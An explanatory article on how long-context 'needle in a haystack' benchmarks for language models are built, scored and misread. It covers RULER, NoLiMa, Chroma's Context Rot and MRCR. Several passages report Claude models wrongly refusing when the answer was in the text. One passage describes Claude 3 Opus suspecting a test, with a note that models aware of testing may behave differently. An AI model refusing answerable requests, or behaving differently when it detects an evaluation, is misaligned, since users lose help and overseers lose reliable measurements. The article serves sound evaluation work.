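When an input is longer than a model's window, some testers cut it to fit. Sassella and colleagues did this, and they warn that a model can still find the needle if it falls in the part that remains. Their scores for models with small windows are close to the share of the text that the model received:

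| Model | Window | Share of a 16,000-token input kept | Score | Share of a 32,000-token input kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMAntino-3-ANITA-8B | 8,000 | 50% | 48.2 | 25% | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 4,000 | 25% | 25.2 | 12.5% | 16.9 |
| Minerva-7B | 4,000 | 25% | 16.1 | 12.5% | 10.1 |

The match is partly luck, since the word-counting tasks don't depend on one needle. Still, the model never received a long input, although its score of 28.5% at 32,000 tokens suggests that it read one poorly. The model might have scored zero if Hsieh and colleagues had treated it as they treated DBRX.

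An exact zero is also worth checking. Velvet-14B, advertised with a 128,000-token window, scored 0.0% at 32,000 tokens. Sassella and colleagues take such collapses as signs of limited robustness, but even a model that reads badly would normally get something right in thousands of replies, so a fault in the set-up is also possible. In the same run, GPT-5 nano scored 87.2% at 4,000 tokens and 91.7% at 16,000. The longer text can hardly have made the tasks easier, so something other than length probably lowered the score at 4,000. Reading a few dozen replies would usually reveal the cause in such cases.

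Cost is a reason to run only part of the suite. The full suite at all six lengths would take more than 1.6 billion input tokens, which would cost over $16,000 at $10 per million tokens. Seeger and colleagues ran only the four of the 13 tasks that need no large extra collections of text, with 100 test examples each. The standard error of a 90% task score is 3 points with 100 examples and 1.3 points with 500. These four tasks also include no question answering, usually the lowest-scoring kind of task, so their average would not be comparable with a 13-task average.

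Finally, a developer may change a model without changing its name. In *Jamba-1.5*, the Jamba Team (2024) at AI21 Labs could not reproduce Gemini 1.5 Pro's RULER results "despite much effort". Gemini often refused or failed to answer, and the team suspected that Google had updated it since Hsieh and colleagues tested the preview version.

The Jamba Team nevertheless kept the published Gemini scores up to 128,000 tokens in their comparison and added their own result at 256,000. Gemini's score drops from 94.4% to 65.1% between those lengths, but the scores come from different runs and perhaps different versions of the model, so length may explain little of the drop. The team concluded that their models were the only ones with a confirmed effective length of 256,000 tokens. AI21 had an interest in that conclusion, and the Gemini result is weak support for it.

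The developers' scores for their own smaller model, Jamba 1.5 Mini, agree more closely with the scores Hsieh and colleagues report. Hsieh and colleagues appear to have tested the model themselves, since they don't mark its scores as taken from developers, and the two sets of results differ by at most 0.8 points at any length up to 128,000 tokens. Open weights make this kind of check easier because the tester can keep the exact version of the model.

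### What to state when reporting a score

A reader needs the following details to judge a RULER score or repeat the test:

- The exact model version, the service or software that ran it, and the date. The tester should mark any scores copied from other reports.
- The version of the suite, since the repository now also points to code for a successor called RULERv2, along with the tasks, any changes to them and the number of examples.
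- The input lengths, the tokenizer that measured them, whether they include the reply, and what the tester did when an input exceeded the window.
- The full prompt, including the chat template, the solved example and any opening words of the answer, plus the limit on reply length and whether the model could reason first.
- The scoring rule, and the score for each task at each length with its standard error.
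- For an effective length, the pass mark and the lengths tested.

Most of this fits in a table and a short note. For Llama 3.1 8B at 32,000 tokens, a developer could write "87.4% over 13 tasks with 500 examples each, standard error 0.3; retrieval 99.6%, variable tracking 98.8%, word counting 54.1%, question answering about 66%." Reporting only "effective length 32,000" would hide that the model got almost half of the word-counting answers wrong.

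## Testing when question and needle share no words

Most needle tests, unlike RULER's question-answering tasks, give the model a key that it can match exactly. The model can then find the needle by literal matching, which means looking for words that also appear in the question. A model that relies on literal matching can do well on needle tests and still miss answers in real documents, because someone asking about a long contract often doesn't know which words the contract uses.

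Kamradt's test shows how much shared words can help. The question is "What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?", and the needle begins "The best thing to do in San Francisco is". Nine of the question's ten words appear in the needle, most of them in the same order. A program could find the needle by word matching alone, picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question.

### Questions that need an association

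*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) is a needle test that removes this help from shared words, because its questions and needles have almost none in common. The share of the question's words that also appear in the relevant passage is 0.069 for NoLiMa, compared with 0.905 for the original needle test.

A NoLiMa needle is linked to its question only by an association or a fact about the world. In one pair, the needle states that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question asks which character has been to Helsinki. The two sentences share only the word "to", so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki.

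NoLiMa has one-hop and two-hop questions. A hop here is a piece of knowledge that the model must supply, not an assignment between variables. For the needle "Then Stuart mentioned that he has been vegan for years", the versions are as follows, with a direct question for comparison:

| Version | Question | What the model must know |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Which character has been vegan for years? | Nothing beyond the text |
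| One-hop | Which character cannot eat fish-based meals? | Vegans don't eat fish |
| Two-hop | Which character cannot eat Brandade? | Vegans don't eat fish, and Brandade contains fish |

Modarressi and colleagues wrote 58 question-needle pairs and tested 13 models with advertised context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 scored less than half as high as they had on short inputs. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Models that reasoned before answering also declined.

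Effective length here is relative to each model's own short-input score, unlike in RULER. It is the longest input at which the model keeps at least 85% of that score. GPT-4o's was 8,000 tokens, a sixteenth of its advertised window.

Modarressi and colleagues attribute the decline to how attention works. When a word occurs in both the question and the needle, attention can easily match the two, so the needle stands out from the filler. Without a shared word, the needle stands out less, and the model is more likely to miss it in a long text.

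*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) offers some support for this account. Its method uses the question to adjust the position information in attention. At 32,000 tokens, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score from 17.2% to 29.1%, but Qwen3-4B's only from 4.0% to 8.3%. Both models scored low even at 4,000 tokens (36.7% and 30.6%), so length was not their only problem.

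Shared words can also mislead a model when they appear in the wrong statement. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) compared four kinds of distractor and found that accuracy tended to be lower when the names in the distractors resembled the target's name. This tendency was stronger for GPT-4.1 and Gemma than for Claude. Only one of the four kinds had much overlap with the target, so the result is close to a single comparison between that kind and the other three.

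### How newer models do

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) ran an adapted version of NoLiMa on 11 models in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, published in October. They measured length in characters, and a million characters of English is roughly 250,000 tokens. The table shows how many of 16 questions some of the models answered correctly when the prompt asked only for the answer:

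| Model | One-hop, 10,000 characters | One-hop, 1 million | Two-hop, 10,000 characters | Two-hop, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 16 | 11 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 14 | 16 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 16 | 16 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 | 8 | 10 | 4 |

GPT-5 barely declined, so the one-hop version was already too easy to show much about the best models of 2025 at this length. Gemini 3 Flash missed five two-hop questions on the shortest input and three on the longest, so something other than length caused its errors. The most informative result came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which at a million characters answered every one-hop question but only six of the two-hop ones, with the same needles and filler. It could evidently find the needle, but often failed when the question required another step.

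With only 16 cases, a score of 13 correct is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 57% to 93%. The cases are also similar, since they all use one book's text and combine two facts (one character is vegan, another is lactose intolerant), two wordings of each fact and four depths. The table can show a collapse like Gemini 2.5 Flash's, but it cannot reliably rank GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which stronger models have since replaced.

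### Chroma's experiments

NoLiMa's questions share almost no words with the needle, while nearly all the words in Kamradt's question appear in it. *Context Rot*, Chroma's July 2025 study of 18 models, tested the range in between, along with several other features of the text. Chroma sells a search database, and its chief executive and a cofounder are two of the study's three authors. Developers have since replaced the models it tested, which include Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Chroma published its code, so a tester can rerun the experiments on current models.

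GPT-4.1 graded the replies to the needle and conversation questions. Chroma adjusted the grading prompt until GPT-4.1 agreed with human graders more than 99% of the time on about 500 needle replies. Chroma measured agreement on the same replies it used to adjust the prompt, so agreement on new replies may be lower.

**Similarity of question and needle.** Chroma wrote one question about writing advice and one about search tools, with eight needles for each. It measured how similar each needle was to its question using five embedding models, which turn texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The similarity scores ranged from 0.445 to 0.775 for the writing needles and from 0.521 to 0.829 for the search needles. On short inputs, the stronger models did well even with the least similar needles. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for the less similar half of the needles.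 The exception was search needles in Paul Graham's essays, where the best models' accuracy stayed about level at every length.

**Distractors.** Chroma took a needle that models usually found and added one or four similar statements. The question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" Counting how many of its 12 words each statement contains shows why a model that relied on literal matching would do badly:

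| Statement | Why it is not the answer | Question words it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Needle: write every week | It is the answer | 9 |
| Write every day | The advice came from a professor | 8 |
| Write each essay in five styles | It was the worst advice | 10 |
| Write each essay in three styles | The classmate was from high school | 10 |
| Write each essay in four styles | The writer no longer thinks it the best | 11 |

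Three of the four distractors share more words with the question than the needle does. Adding one distractor lowered accuracy, and adding all four lowered it further, more so on longer inputs. When Chroma hid the distractors among scientific papers, the models' wrong answers came most often from the "worst advice" and "high school" distractors. Neither of these has the most words in common with the question, so word overlap doesn't fully explain which distractors mislead a model.

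When they failed, Claude models, especially Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, often replied that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a distractor's content with confidence. Both count as wrong, but the confident answer would do much more harm to a user who acted on it.

**Ordered and shuffled text.** All 18 models Chroma tested did better on average when the filler's sentences were shuffled than when they formed a coherent essay. A haystack of unconnected sentences may therefore give higher scores than the continuous prose of a real document. Chroma does not know why shuffling helps, and one might expect a needle to stand out more in a coherent essay, where it interrupts the argument.

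**Questions about conversations.** Chroma used 306 questions from LongMemEval, a test in which a model answers questions about a user's earlier chats. One is how many days passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomato saplings. Each model answered once with the full chat history, about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version, and letting models reason first narrowed the gap without closing it. The gap was widest for Claude models, largely because they declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, wrongly replied that the history gave no dates for the workshop and the planting.

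The short version removes both the length and the need to search, so this comparison measures their combined effect. To separate the two effects, a tester could put the relevant parts at the end of the full history, which keeps the length but makes those parts easier to find.

In the last experiment, the model had to copy a text that repeated one word, with a single different word somewhere in it, such as "apples" among repetitions of "apple". The texts ran from 25 to 10,000 words. Chroma scored each copy by the number of single-character edits needed to turn it into the original, adjusted for length. All models got worse as the text grew, and they placed the odd word most accurately when it came early. Some models wrote words that were not in the text, and Gemini models typically began doing this at 500 to 750 words.

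Chroma excluded replies that did not attempt the task, which made up 2.89% of Claude Opus 4's replies, 2.55% of GPT-4.1's and 4.21% of Qwen3-8B's. It also turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum. Because the output is as long as the input, the test measures how well a model copies long text exactly more than how well it finds information. It is weak evidence about finding needles, but relevant to anyone who needs a model to reproduce a long table or file.

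### Finding the needle and reading it

A model may answer a NoLiMa question wrongly either because it didn't find the needle or because it found the needle but didn't connect it to the question. Banerjee and colleagues tried to separate these causes by numbering the lines of the haystack and asking for both the answer and the lines that support it. Their strict score counts a reply only if both are right.

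If the model gives the right line but the wrong answer, it seems to have found the needle but not drawn the inference. If both are wrong, it probably never found the needle. If the answer is right but the line is wrong, the model may have guessed, or it may have lost track of where it read the fact. A tester should record all four outcomes, because the strict score alone doesn't distinguish between these failures.

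On two-hop questions at a million characters, Gemini 3 Flash answered 15 of 16 correctly and cited the needle in all 15. GPT-5 got 14 right and cited the needle in 13 of them, and GPT-4.1 got 11 right and cited it in 10. The correct answers were therefore rarely guesses.

Asking for citations also changes the answers, so scores with and without them are not interchangeable. At 500,000 characters, Gemini 3 Flash's correct two-hop answers rose from 11 to 16 when it had to cite its source. At 200,000 characters, GPT-4o's fell from 14 to 7.

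Banerjee and colleagues then let the models write up to three sentences of reasoning before the answer and citation. Average accuracy rose by 12.3 points on two-hop questions and 2.2 points on one-hop questions. Reasoning may help partly by turning the search back into literal matching. Once a model has written that Brandade contains fish and that a vegan can't eat it, its own text contains the word "vegan", which is also in the needle. The gains therefore don't prove that the models had already found the needle and only needed help with the inference.

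In the study's title, "retrieval" refers to software that selects passages for a model to read. Banerjee and colleagues found that this software also performs poorly when the question and needle share no words. They split a million-character haystack into about 5,700 pieces and ranked them by similarity to the question. To include the evidence for every question, the software had to return 96 pieces for one-hop questions and 890 for two-hop questions. A second model that reordered the results did much better, and always put the one-hop needle first. Chroma's results alone therefore don't justify replacing long inputs with a search database, since a simple search can miss the same needles.

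### Is it still a test of long context?

The main objection to NoLiMa is that it tests more than the ability to use a long input. Chroma points out that 42 of the 58 pairs (72.4%) require outside knowledge. A model with no information about the Kiasma museum will fail the Helsinki question at any input length, and two-hop questions require a further inference.

The short-input score partly addresses this objection. GPT-4o's 99.3% shows that it had nearly all the necessary knowledge and could make the inferences, so its lower scores on longer inputs came from the added text. This control works less well for models with low short-input scores, such as the two small Qwen models, because their errors on long inputs come from both missing knowledge and the added length.

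Modarressi and colleagues also changed the question while keeping the needle and the length the same. With direct questions, which share words with the needle, scores stayed close to perfect at 32,000 tokens. In another version, they listed possible answers in the question, which put the right character's name in both the question and the needle. The model still had to make the association, but scores were much higher than without the list. This is good evidence that the lack of shared words, and not just the difficulty of the inference, causes much of the decline.

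Chroma's test avoids relying on outside knowledge in a different way, by stating the answer in the text and varying only how closely the needle's wording resembles the question. Accuracy still fell more with length when the needle was less similar. The test's weakness is that a less similar needle may also be a vaguer answer, though the stronger models did well on short inputs, which suggests that most needles were clear enough.

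Banerjee and colleagues tried a more direct remedy by adding the missing fact, in a sentence saying that Brandade is a fish-based dish, so the text contained more of what a two-hop question requires. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 cited both sentences at least 95% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the main needle 64.6% of the time and the added fact only 21.4%. It may still have noticed the added fact, since a model that already knows what Brandade is doesn't need to cite it.

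To remove that ambiguity, the researchers planted false facts, such as falafel containing minced lamb, and asked questions that depended on them. A model that relied on what it learned in training instead of the text would conclude that a vegan can eat falafel. Average answer accuracy fell only from 76.2% to 69.2%, so most models apparently followed the text. But only 44.0% of replies had both the right answer and the right citations, so about a quarter had a correct answer with incomplete evidence.

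These controls show that the model had the necessary knowledge, or that the text supplied it, but a long input may still impair the inference. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that accuracy falls as inputs grow even when the model has retrieved all the evidence. A NoLiMa score therefore measures finding and reasoning together. It suits predicting how a model will handle questions in unfamiliar wording, but finding out what went wrong also requires the direct questions.

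Some correct answers may also be lucky guesses. If Stuart is the only character whose diet the text mentions, a model can name him in answer to any food question without knowing what Brandade is. A tester can guard against this by planting a second character with an unrelated restriction, such as a nut allergy. Lactose intolerance would be a poor choice because some Brandade recipes include milk, so the question could have two correct answers.

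## Checking whether a score is too high or too low

In December 2023, Anthropic raised Claude 2.1's score on Kamradt's test from 27% to 98% by adding one sentence to the prompt. The model had not changed, so at least one of the scores was a poor measure of how well it could find the needle. Prompt wording is one of several things that can make a score higher or lower than a model's real ability warrants, and a tester can check for most of them with extra runs.

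### One sentence in the prompt

According to Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, Anthropic started Claude's reply with the sentence "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", so the obvious way to continue was to quote the needle. Before this change, Claude had often replied that the essays gave no definitive answer.

Anthropic attributed these replies to how it had trained Claude 2.1. The training used long real documents and taught the model to avoid unsupported claims, and Claude 2.1 gave 30% fewer incorrect answers than Claude 2.0. Anthropic believed the training also made the model reluctant to rely on a single sentence that didn't fit the text around it.

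Two small experiments support this explanation. In the first, Anthropic added a line declaring 23 May "National Needle Hunting Day" to the text of a US spending bill. Claude mentioned the line but was reluctant to treat the holiday as real. In the second, Anthropic asked about a sentence that was already in one of Graham's essays and shuffled the essays to place it at different depths. Claude answered correctly at every depth with the original prompt. However, Anthropic also reports that the new prompt improved results on this question and gives its accuracy as 90–95%, which is hard to reconcile with the original prompt's perfect results.

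The wording of the question may have contributed to the refusals. In Anthropic's quotation, the question is about the "most fun" thing to do in San Francisco, while the needle is about the "best" thing. A cautious reader could fairly say that the text doesn't answer the question.

Arize avoided this mismatch by using a new random number as the needle in each trial and searching the reply for it. The added sentence cut Claude 2.1's misses from 165 to 74, but Arize couldn't reproduce the 98%. In some of the remaining misses, the model probably had failed to find the needle.

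The added sentence is partly fair elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has. Anthropic's *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023), published two months before Kamradt's test, advised users to have Claude extract relevant quotes before answering, which anyone with a long document can do. Willison (2024), in *Long context prompting tips*, found similar advice in Anthropic's documentation.

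The added wording is also partly tuned to the test. Anthropic chose the exact wording after seeing the failures and measured its effect on the same needle. It suits a test whose answer is always one sentence, and it presupposes that a relevant sentence exists. So 98% is a reasonable estimate of how often Claude 2.1 could locate the sandwich sentence, while 27% is closer to what a user would have got by asking the question without the added wording.

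A prompt that overcomes refusals may also encourage a model to invent answers, so a tester should run both prompts on questions with and without an answer in the text. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models on both kinds of question, using documents generated from a database. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen3 235B was 89% accurate overall but invented answers to 23% of the questions about absent facts. GLM 4.5 was 97% accurate and invented answers to fewer than 2%.

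Roig used two kinds of unanswerable question. Some asked about a person or thing that appeared nowhere, much like OneRuler's None-NIAH task, and others asked for an optional detail missing from a particular document. Someone running a needle test can add the second kind by asking for a detail the needle doesn't include.

When comparing models, the tester should put equal effort into each one's prompt. Arize tried several templates to compare the models at their best. A developer that tunes the prompt for its own model but uses a default prompt for the others will exaggerate its model's lead.

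### Needles that look planted

In March 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus said during a needle test that it might be being tested, according to an account by Anthropic prompt engineer Alex Albert that VentureBeat reproduced. The question was about pizza toppings, and the documents were about programming languages, startups and finding work one loves. Opus quoted the sentence about figs, prosciutto and goat cheese, then suggested that someone had inserted it as a joke or "to test if I was paying attention". Its reply opened with almost the same words that Anthropic had added to the prompt for Claude 2.1, so the company was probably still using that prompt.

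VentureBeat cautions that Opus could have learned about needle tests from its training data, so the remark is not in itself evidence of self-awareness. Albert described one reply and didn't say how often this happened. Anthropic's release announcement, carried by AIwire (2024), says it happened in some cases and that recall was above 99%. Anthropic used 30 needle-and-question pairs and a varied collection of documents to make the test more robust, but a needle about pizza still looked odd among essays on programming.

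A needle that doesn't fit the surrounding text may be easier to find than one that does. *Context Rot* gives some reason to doubt this, since models did better when Chroma shuffled the filler, which should have made the needle less conspicuous. A tester can measure the effect directly by replacing the usual question with a request to identify the sentence that doesn't belong. If the model names the needle, it can find it without the question.

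The tester can then compare the result with the score on a needle that fits the text, made by changing a date or a price in an existing sentence. If the source is a well-known document, a model that answers with the original date is relying on what it learned in training.

The remark also raises a wider problem. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than in ordinary use, which can make results too high or too low. In a needle test, a model might search more carefully than it would for an ordinary clause, which would raise the score, or distrust the planted sentence, as Claude 2.1 apparently did with the holiday, which would lower it. Albert's example doesn't show whether the suspicion affected Opus's answer, which was correct.

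RULER's prompts make the test obvious because they include a notice that the text contains a hidden number and that a quiz will follow. A tester can run the same needles with and without that notice and compare the scores. Counting the replies that mention a test is also useful. Comparing their accuracy with that of the other replies is weaker evidence, though, because the most conspicuous needles may be both the easiest to find and the most likely to prompt a mention of a test.

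### Training on the test's form

RULER's code is public, so anyone can generate unlimited training examples with it. Seeger and colleagues did this openly. For each of four tasks, they generated 500 examples, trained on 400 and tested on the other 100. The training and test examples had different numbers and names but the same filler, needle wording and question. With the best of their cache rules, the fine-tuned model scored between 96% and 100% on all four tasks at about 256,000 tokens.

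The method is sound for its purpose, which was to compare ways of training a model with limited memory. But it would be misleading to compare these scores with those of models that had no such training.

Fine-tuning a model on the test itself can greatly raise its score. According to *Needle in the Haystack for Memory Based Large Language Models* (2024), a model using Infini-attention, a technique for handling very long inputs, found every passkey in texts of up to a million tokens after fine-tuning on the passkey test. Without that fine-tuning, its recall was around 10% at 128,000 tokens.

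*BABILong* (2024), a test that hides the facts from bAbI's short stories in long background text, provides similar evidence. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B on 1,000 examples of a single task made their scores uniform across all input lengths. RMT models built on GPT-2, with only 137 million parameters, beat GPT-4 after training on each task separately, though GPT-4 is probably still the better choice for reading a long contract.

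An earlier paper on the same test, *In Search of Needles in a 11M Haystack* (2024), helps explain the result. It examined RMT's memory and found that the model had learned to tell the important facts from the background text and store them until the question came. This is a real skill, but it depends on the facts having a recognizable form. RMT did far worse when Das and colleagues put new places in the stories.

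Training on synthetic needles can improve performance on real text. *From Artificial Needles to Real Haystacks* (Xiong, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned models to look up numerical keys and values. GPT-3.5 Turbo then improved by 10.5% on questions about 20 real documents when the answer was in the tenth.

Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, found much less benefit when they used the same key-value data at 32,000 tokens, where Xiong and colleagues had used about 4,000. The table gives F1 scores for Llama 3 8B on three tasks with real text, after fine-tuning on different kinds of data:

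| Fine-tuning data | Find one relevant paragraph | Link three facts | Cite the supporting documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Artificial lists and dictionaries | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Best synthetic data for the task | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Real examples of the task | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

Training on the artificial lists and dictionaries, which most resemble needle tests, gave less than half the improvement of training on real examples on every task. Zhao and colleagues traced part of the gap to retrieval heads, the attention heads that pick out information from earlier text. Synthetic data trained many of the same heads as real data, but less effectively.

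For commercial models, readers can usually only suspect that training on test-like examples raised a score, because developers seldom publish their full training data and a model may score well on RULER simply because it is good at finding strings. The Gemini Team's statement that it targeted MRCR-V2 shows that the test influenced development, but not that the team trained on examples in the same form.

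To look for this kind of training, a tester can change one feature of the test at a time:

| Change | Example | What a large drop suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New names and numbers | A different random seed | The model memorized particular examples |
| New wording | "The locker code for harbor is 4821730" | The model relies on RULER's sentence |
| New kind of value | A colour instead of a seven-digit number | The model looks for digits |
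| New filler | Court records instead of the "grass is green" sentences | The model learned to skip those sentences |

Testers often change only the random seed. Roig regenerates documents from new seeds to guard against contamination, which prevents a model from reciting memorized answers. The model may still be familiar with the form, because the new documents come from the same templates. The question should also use the same key as the needle in every version, because otherwise a drop in the score may come from the loss of literal matching.

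A lower score on reworded needles isn't enough to show that the original score was too high, because the reworded test may be harder for every model. The best control is the same model before the training in question. Suppose training raises a model's score from 60% to 98% on RULER's own needles and from 55% to 70% on reworded ones. The model gained 38 points on the original needles but only 15 on the reworded ones, so about 40% of the gain carried over. People testing a commercial model usually can't get the version from before the training, so they can only compare the model's drop with other models' drops.

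### Code and search tools

A model that can run code doesn't have to read the haystack. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that stores the whole prompt as a variable in a Python session. The model first receives only basic information, such as the prompt's length and a short opening extract, and then writes code to search the text or send parts of it to another model instance. With this system, GPT-5 did well on RULER's single-needle task at about a million tokens, nearly four times its 272,000-token input limit.

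One line of code that searches for "magic number" would find that needle in a text of any length. A score obtained this way measures the whole system, and the model's attention may have processed only a few hundred tokens of the text. *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors* (Cao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar approach, in which coding agents keep the text in files and work on it with their usual tools. This can be a sensible way to handle long documents, but it doesn't show that the model can use a long context window.

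Results on practical tasks need the same caution. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* found that agents that successfully repaired software typically used fewer than 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, and that longer runs succeeded less often. It concluded that the agents succeeded mainly by dividing the work into short steps.

The simplest check is to turn the tools off. If that isn't possible, the tester can read the log of tool calls and compare the haystack's length with the input tokens in the largest single model call. The total across all model calls is misleading because an agent usually resends its earlier messages with each call, so the total can be large even if the agent never read the whole text.

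Tools can also lower a score. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, ran the recursive system on 20 of RULER's single-needle questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered all 20 correctly without the system, 17 with it, and 14 when the copies of the model could call further copies. The average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3 and then 344.5. A loss of three answers could easily be chance, but a loss of six is less likely to be.

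In one failure, the model listed the "magic numbers" of nuclear physics (2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126) instead of the number in the text. The question had asked for the magic numbers "for unknown", which looks like a placeholder that the test program should have replaced with the key, though Wang attributes the failure to the recursion. Reading a few complete prompts before a run would catch such a fault.

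Testers who want to measure the model and its tools together need a task that a text search can't solve. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) includes one with 320 shuffled records of past Python computations. In each of eight steps, the agent must find a record whose function does what the step requires and whose input matches. Searching for the input narrows the choice, but some functions give the same result on the recorded example and different results on other inputs. A wrong choice can change what the agent looks for in later steps.

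### Scores that are too low

Wang's study also contains a score that was probably far too low. On OOLONG, a test that requires information from almost every entry in a long text, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0 out of 20 without the recursive system. Wang read the replies and found that the model had reached the answers but had written long explanations instead of using the required format. The paper still presents the rise to 42.1% with the system as a major improvement, although much of it may come from better formatting. Kimi K2's replies all failed at first because the program that extracted the answers couldn't handle the markers around the model's reasoning.

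RULER's format causes similar trouble for newer models. Kim and colleagues note that RULER was designed for base models, which continue a text and have not been trained to follow instructions. This helps explain why its prompts end with the opening words of the answer. *LoongRL* (2025) reports that models trained to reason tend not to complete the sentence directly, so the researchers removed those words and allowed replies of up to 8,192 tokens. With the 30-token limit that Seeger and colleagues set for variable tracking, a reasoning model would run out of space before it named a variable.

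Raising the token limit doesn't help if the model gets stuck repeating itself. Roig counted the replies that reached the limit before the answer was complete, and found that endless repetition was up to 48 times as common at a temperature of zero as at a temperature of one. Many testers choose zero for consistency, and it still gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases, so testers should count the unfinished replies before changing the setting.

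Copying can also make a score misleading. On long inputs, Yi-34B mostly repeated the solved example in RULER's common-words task, so its score is weak evidence of whether it could count words. The same behaviour appeared in LWM and LongAlpaca, and less often in other models, such as Mixtral. When the example was removed, Yi copied from the beginning of the input instead. Hsieh and colleagues suggest this was due to attention sinks, which are tokens at the start of a text that attract a lot of attention whatever they contain.

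Yi's failure was real, since a user would also have received a useless reply. Rewording the question probably wouldn't fix it. Moving the example to the end, next to the question, would help show whether Yi copies the example itself or whatever text comes first.

Before accepting a low score, a tester should sort the failed replies by type:

| Failed reply | Possible cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
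| Stops before the answer | Reply limit or endless repetition | A higher limit, then a higher temperature |
| Says the text has no answer | Reluctance or a missed needle | Asking for the most relevant sentence first |
| Repeats the solved example | Copying | Moving or removing the example |
| Contains the right answer | Scoring rule or extraction program | Correcting the program and rescoring the saved replies |
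| Gives another planted value | Confusion with a distractor | Nothing, since the error is genuine |

Any change to the prompt or settings should apply to the whole test, including the questions the model got right. Rerunning only the failures can raise the score but never lower it, even though the model may get some of the other questions wrong after the change.

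## Recognising a test that models have outgrown

Once a tester has fixed the prompt and the scoring rule, strong models may get everything right. A test is saturated when most of the models it compares score near the maximum. It then no longer separates them, though they may still differ a lot in ways it can't measure.

### What a score near 100% leaves out

A model that finds a needle 99% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 independent trials without a mistake, since 0.99^100 is about 0.37. For a model that succeeds 99.9% of the time, the chance is 90%. Both could easily get a perfect score, although the first fails ten times as often.

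The difference matters for work that needs many lookups. If an agent must find 100 facts in a long log and finds each one 99% of the time, it will get the whole set right in 37% of runs. The table extends the calculation. Its last column gives the number of trials in a row that a model must pass for a tester to say, with 95% confidence, that the model's success rate is at least as high as the figure on the left.

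| Success rate per lookup | All of 10 succeed | All of 100 succeed | All of 1,000 succeed | Passes in a row needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost never | 59 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 29,956 |

OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra. At that price, demonstrating a 99% success rate on inputs of 900,000 tokens would cost about $2,700, and demonstrating 99.9% would cost about $27,000, so extra trials are an expensive way to distinguish between models that score near 100%. If failures were independent, a model with 99% average success would complete 37% of its 100-lookup jobs. Real failures tend to cluster, so it would probably complete more, but the actual share can't be calculated from the test score alone.

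Scores on a test can stop rising well below 100% because some questions are ambiguous, some reference answers are wrong, and some correct replies fail on formatting. A tester can estimate how much of the remaining gap comes from such faults by reading the failures. This takes little time at this stage, since a model that scores 97% on 500 examples has failed only 15. If most of those 15 are due to faults in the test, a better model has little room to improve on the score. The tester can also rank the models again on a fresh set of examples. If the order changes, the test is not reliably separating them.

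Saturation also depends on which models the tester is comparing. A test that the leading commercial models all pass may still rank small open-weight models well.

### From the sandwich to eight tapir poems

Kamradt's needle test was useful for ranking the best models for only a few months. Kamradt published it in November 2023, and by March 2024 Anthropic was reporting recall above 99% for Claude 3 Opus. Also in 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 99.6% over RULER's eight retrieval tasks at 128,000 tokens. Chroma observes that such near-perfect scores have led people to assume that models do equally well on every long-context task.

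MRCR, in which the model must reproduce one of several replies to identical requests, stayed difficult for longer. When Mai and Attia tested ten models in 2025, a few months after OpenAI released its public version, the best average was 0.256. The strongest model could already handle the easiest setting, though. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, a leaderboard for the version with two identical requests and 128,000 tokens, lists GPT-5 at 95.2% and the next of its nine models at 76.1%. That setting left little room to measure further improvement in GPT-5 but was still useful for testing the other eight.

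Developers now mostly report the version with eight identical requests, at lengths up to a million tokens. In March 2026 the leading models' scores on it differed widely. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 76% and Gemini 3 Pro at 24.5% at a million tokens, and GPT-5.4 at 36.6% on inputs between 512,000 and a million. A model that found all eight replies and picked one at random would score at least 12.5%, so Gemini 3 Pro's score was not far above that minimum.

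Six months later there was little room left at the top. The table combines figures from OpenAI, from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page and from two secondary sources, *Long Context Benchmarks* and the blog CodingFleet:

| Model | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | – | 36.6 | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
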